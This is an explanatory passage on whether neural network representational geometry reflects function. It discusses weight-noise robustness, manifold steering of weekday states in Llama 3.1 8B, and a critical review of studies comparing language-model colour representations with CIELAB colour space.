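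Some pressures push a network towards the constrained solutions and others don't. Neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs restricts the hidden geometry to one that follows the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise and $P$ training examples collected in $X$, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2+c\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Take a network with one hidden unit, weights of 1 and 1, and an input of 1. The first two terms add up to 2. Multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum to 100.01. A network that must tolerate imprecise weights therefore can't stretch its representation freely.

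Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden states, and so RDMs that correlate at 1, but compute different functions because their outgoing weights differ. For example, one network could use both units of the four-colour rectangle to name the colour, while another uses only the first unit to report whether the light is reddish.

Braun and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how it classified any training image. They had to optimise for this result, and the network's geometry initially followed the task. Ordinary training from small random weights probably favours such geometries, so the result shows only that geometry can be changed independently of function, not that the two typically differ. Still, a match between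 two trained systems may reflect a shared bias towards small or robust weights as much as a shared function.

### What evidence of use would add

Interventions provide the missing evidence, because if a system uses a geometry, moving its states within it should change its behaviour predictably. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They asked it questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days lay in order around a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve through the model's output probabilities.

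Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's state with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another. When the points followed the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most probable answer moved through Wednesday and Thursday. When they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces naturally. Averaged over four tasks, involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far along the straight line as along the curve.

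They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for states that would produce it. For weekdays, the states they found followed the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures for ages were only 0.47 and 0.24. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model predicting numbers scattered around a mean. Steering along the curve of the model's states kept the predictions much closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did.

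These experiments show that the position of a state affects the answer, which no similarity score can show. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the relations among states. Layer 28 is close to the output, where states that lead to similar answers would probably lie close together anyway. The interventions also moved a state within an existing geometry without changing the geometry.

A stricter test would change the geometry. In a model that compares colours, a researcher could shift the states for "orange" and "green" towards each other at an early layer, then ask which of two colours is more like a third. If the model uses the distances between these states, its answers should now treat orange and green as more alike, while its grammar and its answers about months stay the same. As a control, the researcher could shift the states by the same amount in other directions. If those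 shifts changed the colour answers just as much, the effect would come from disturbing the model and not from the geometry of colour.

### Do language models capture the structure of colour space?

The best-known study of this question is *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* by Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021). They used data from 51 people who had each named 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names. For each name, they averaged the positions of its samples in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate perceived differences. They then used RSA to compare these averages with the states of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

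*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) covers five text-only models and one that also processes images. Its stimuli were color descriptions such as "dark green" and "dull teal", and its main measure was CKA with a radial kernel. The table shows how far each study supports the steps of the argument.

| Step | Abdou and colleagues | Loyola and colleagues |
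|---|---|---|
| Null | Best layers significant, shuffled colours not | Shuffled and random data near zero |
| Untrained network | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simple features | Word counts up to 0.17, fixed word vectors 0.23, BERT up to 0.26 | Effect of basic colour words measured, not removed |
| Ceiling | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Measure tracks function | Not tested | Correlated with probe accuracy, mixed results |
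| Use of the geometry | Not tested | Left to future work |

BERT's best score was a Kendall's τ of 0.26. The 18 colours have 153 distances between them, and a τ of 0.26 means that about 63% of the 11,628 pairs of distances are in the same order in the model as in the colour space. If the distances were normally distributed, this τ would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.4. Scores were significant from 0.16 upwards but not at 0.14 or below. With a threshold of 0.15, BERT's calibrated score would be about 0.13.

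Abdou and colleagues report each model's best layer. For words without a sentence, BERT's best layer reached 0.16 but its average over layers was only 0.01, so the choice of layer matters a lot. With sentences, the average was about 0.2, and the result is much more secure. In one condition, they put every colour word into the same 366 sentences, so differences in context can't explain the match there.

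Most of the match is available without a language model, since fastText's fixed word vectors scored only 0.03 below BERT's best. Scores did mostly rise with size across smaller versions of BERT, from 0.08 to 0.16. The lack of a control for word frequency is a more serious gap than the lack of an untrained network, which would probably score near zero on single words. Abdou and colleagues tested whether common colour words align better than rare ones, but not whether differences in frequency could produce the match.

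They also fitted a linear map from the models' states to colour space. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variance than a control map fitted to shuffled colours. This is weaker evidence about the models than the RSA result, though it looks much stronger. The state for each colour sample was a weighted average of the 18 word vectors, with weights that depended on how often people had used each name. A regression without a penalty could therefore learn each word's position in colour space from the training samples, and would predict new samples just as well if the 18 vectors were random. Abdou and colleagues did use a penalty, so the arrangement of the vectors matters somewhat. But simple word counts scored 70 to 72 points, which suggests that most of the success comes from people's naming data.

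Shared words create a similar problem for the newer study. "Dark green" and "light green" have similar states in any model that averages over words, even an untrained one, because both contain "green". The two phrases also name similar colours. Loyola and colleagues found CKA scores of 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contained a basic colour word and only 0.07 to 0.10 for the others. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the score for English descriptions with a basic colour word was highest at layer 0, before the network had processed anything. The obvious control is an untrained network. Random data can't replace it because they contain no shared words.

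For random samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layer of each text-only model scored 0.20 to 0.26 and the last layer 0.08 to 0.17. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models' perceptual structure peaks early and then collapses. Some of these scores may be due to chance. If the two tables of similarities had 4 and 25 effective dimensions, the chance level would be √(4 × 25)/121, or about 0.08, as high as the lowest last-layer score. With the full set of 4,677 descriptions, it would be only 0.002. Loyola and colleagues also found that layers with more effective dimensions match colour space better, with correlations of 0.76 to nearly 1. Chance could explain part of this relation in small samples, because the chance level of CKA also rises with the number of effective dimensions.

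Neither study estimated a ceiling. CIELAB distances contain no measurement noise because they come from a formula, but that doesn't make a perfect score a reasonable target for a system that has only read text. A better reference would be the scores of people who judge how alike colours are from their names alone, as Shepard and Chipman's subjects judged the shapes of American states. Congenitally blind people would be an especially apt comparison. Abdou and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth have a striking understanding of colour similarity.

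The evidence that the measure tracks function is thin. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes to tell warm colours from cool ones, with up to 96.7% accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy correlated with CKA across layers at 0.70, and the p-value of 0.035 implies about nine layers. Of 120 such correlations, covering several measures and tasks, 15 were significant, while chance alone would produce about six. The mean absolute correlation was 0.38, compared with an expected 0.29 for unrelated quantities across nine layers. The probes also did best at layers 2 to 6 in three models whose alignment in the English samples peaked at layer 0.

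Even a solid match would not establish which domain the states are about. When Loyola and colleagues compared representations of the same colours described in different languages, the early layers scored 0.56 to 0.71, far above the match with colour space. They infer that the models learn how people talk about colours rather than how colours look. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because two language representations probably have more effective dimensions than CIELAB and therefore a higher chance level. Their inference is still plausible. In Abdou and colleagues' data, too, the match came mostly from broad clusters, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, and the order within clusters did not agree consistently.

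The studies support the claim that text-trained models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive colours. They don't show that the hues close into a circle, since no test addressed that directly. They also don't show that the models use this arrangement to represent colour, because neither study changed the arrangement and checked whether the models' answers about colour changed with it.
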